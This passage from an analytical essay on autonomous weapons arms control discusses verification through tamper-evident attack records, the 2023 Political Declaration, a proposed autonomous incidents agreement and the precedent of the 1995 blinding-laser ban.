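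Such a rule would still be hard to check. Outsiders can often see what a weapon hit, but the damage does not show whether a person or software chose the target. The rule might make a government more confident that its rival will keep people in control if it gave the rival's officers and lawyers grounds to object. It would help less where officers are not free to do so.

### Records of past attacks

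In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check that weapons were under human control without opening the software to inspectors. Armed forces would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the order the operator gave. They would also give an international body a short code computed from the record. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if anyone altered the record later, it would no longer produce the same code. If an attack looked suspicious, the body could ask for the record and use the code to check that it was the original.

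This partly solves the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would see a few old records and no software. It could also detect frequent cheating. If 5 per cent of an army's attacks had no human approval and inspectors checked 50 records at random, they would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack.

That figure depends on the records being complete and honest. An army could leave out an attack, although the victims might report it and expose the missing code. It could also have software produce the approvals, or have an operator approve hundreds of targets an hour without properly checking them.

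Jamming is a bigger problem. A drone without a radio link, like the later V2U, cannot send back images or receive approval, so its operator can record only the order to launch it. Requiring approval of each target would ban such drones wherever the link fails, which is where armies most want them.

Records also show only what an army has already done. An army could have a perfect record in peacetime and still let its drones choose their own targets on the first day of a war. The scheme would therefore do more to restrain autonomous targeting in a long conflict than to reassure a neighbour who fears a surprise attack.

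### Promises and incident reports

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is less demanding. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it and says it has begun to create shared norms. But the declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections, and neither Russia nor China had joined by the end of 2024.

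By Kydd's reasoning, a promise reassures a rival only if a greedy state would be reluctant to make it. Even a greedy state wants weapons that work and obey its orders, so it could endorse the declaration while giving up little. The declaration may reduce accidents, but rivals can learn almost nothing about a state's motives from its endorsement.

Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between warships, and Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". Under the proposed agreement, states would tell each other about AI-enabled systems they had deployed, so that a malfunction was less likely to look like an attack.

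Such an agreement would address Altmann and Sauer's worry that two swarms could start a war that neither government ordered. It might improve crisis stability, but both sides would keep their weapons and could still build more swarms.

Horowitz points out several limits to the agreement. Autonomy is hard to observe, so some doubt would remain about what a state had reported. The agreement would work best in peacetime. States would also worry about revealing their capabilities or helping a rival make its AI more reliable. He suggests starting with technology that makes weapons safer without making them more effective, but says it is unclear how this would work technically.

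A government could describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction. If a weapon really did malfunction, the government might be able to use stored records to show that nobody had ordered the attack. Doing so would reveal an embarrassing fault, which would make its explanation more believable than an apology alone.

Greedy and security-seeking states both have reason to avoid a war that neither has chosen, so both might sign an incidents agreement. This makes such an agreement easier to reach than a limit on weapons, but it also means that signing one reveals little about a state's motives.

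### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. They worked by consensus then too, so the consensus rule cannot by itself explain why they have failed to ban autonomous weapons. The laser ban has no inspections. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, it should have been hard to check, because armies use many other lasers, for example to measure distances and guide bombs.

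The ban has largely held anyway. Sauer attributes this to blinding lasers being "an exotic niche capability" that states could give up with little military disadvantage. In the original stag hunt, a state that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose instead that being the only side without blinding lasers is no worse than both sides having them, so that it is worth 2. Holding back then earns an average of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, while building still earns 2 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will do the same, so neither side needs inspectors.

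Autonomy is worth far more to an army, and Sauer doubts that anything else could replace it. In the machine-speed game, a side scored −3 if it was the only one without autonomy.

Timing also helped, because governments gave up blinding lasers before their armies had come to depend on them. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who studies automated warfare, told the Los Angeles Times that countries find it much harder to give up a weapon once it has proved useful in battle. He thinks campaigners against autonomous weapons have "basically lost that race".

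The precedent is most relevant to autonomous weapons that an army could do without. The 1995 ban covered one use of lasers and allowed the rest, much as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow missile defences. But small drones in Ukraine already hunt individual soldiers, and pilots choose most of the targets. An army that expects heavy jamming may see software that could choose those targets as more than a niche weapon.
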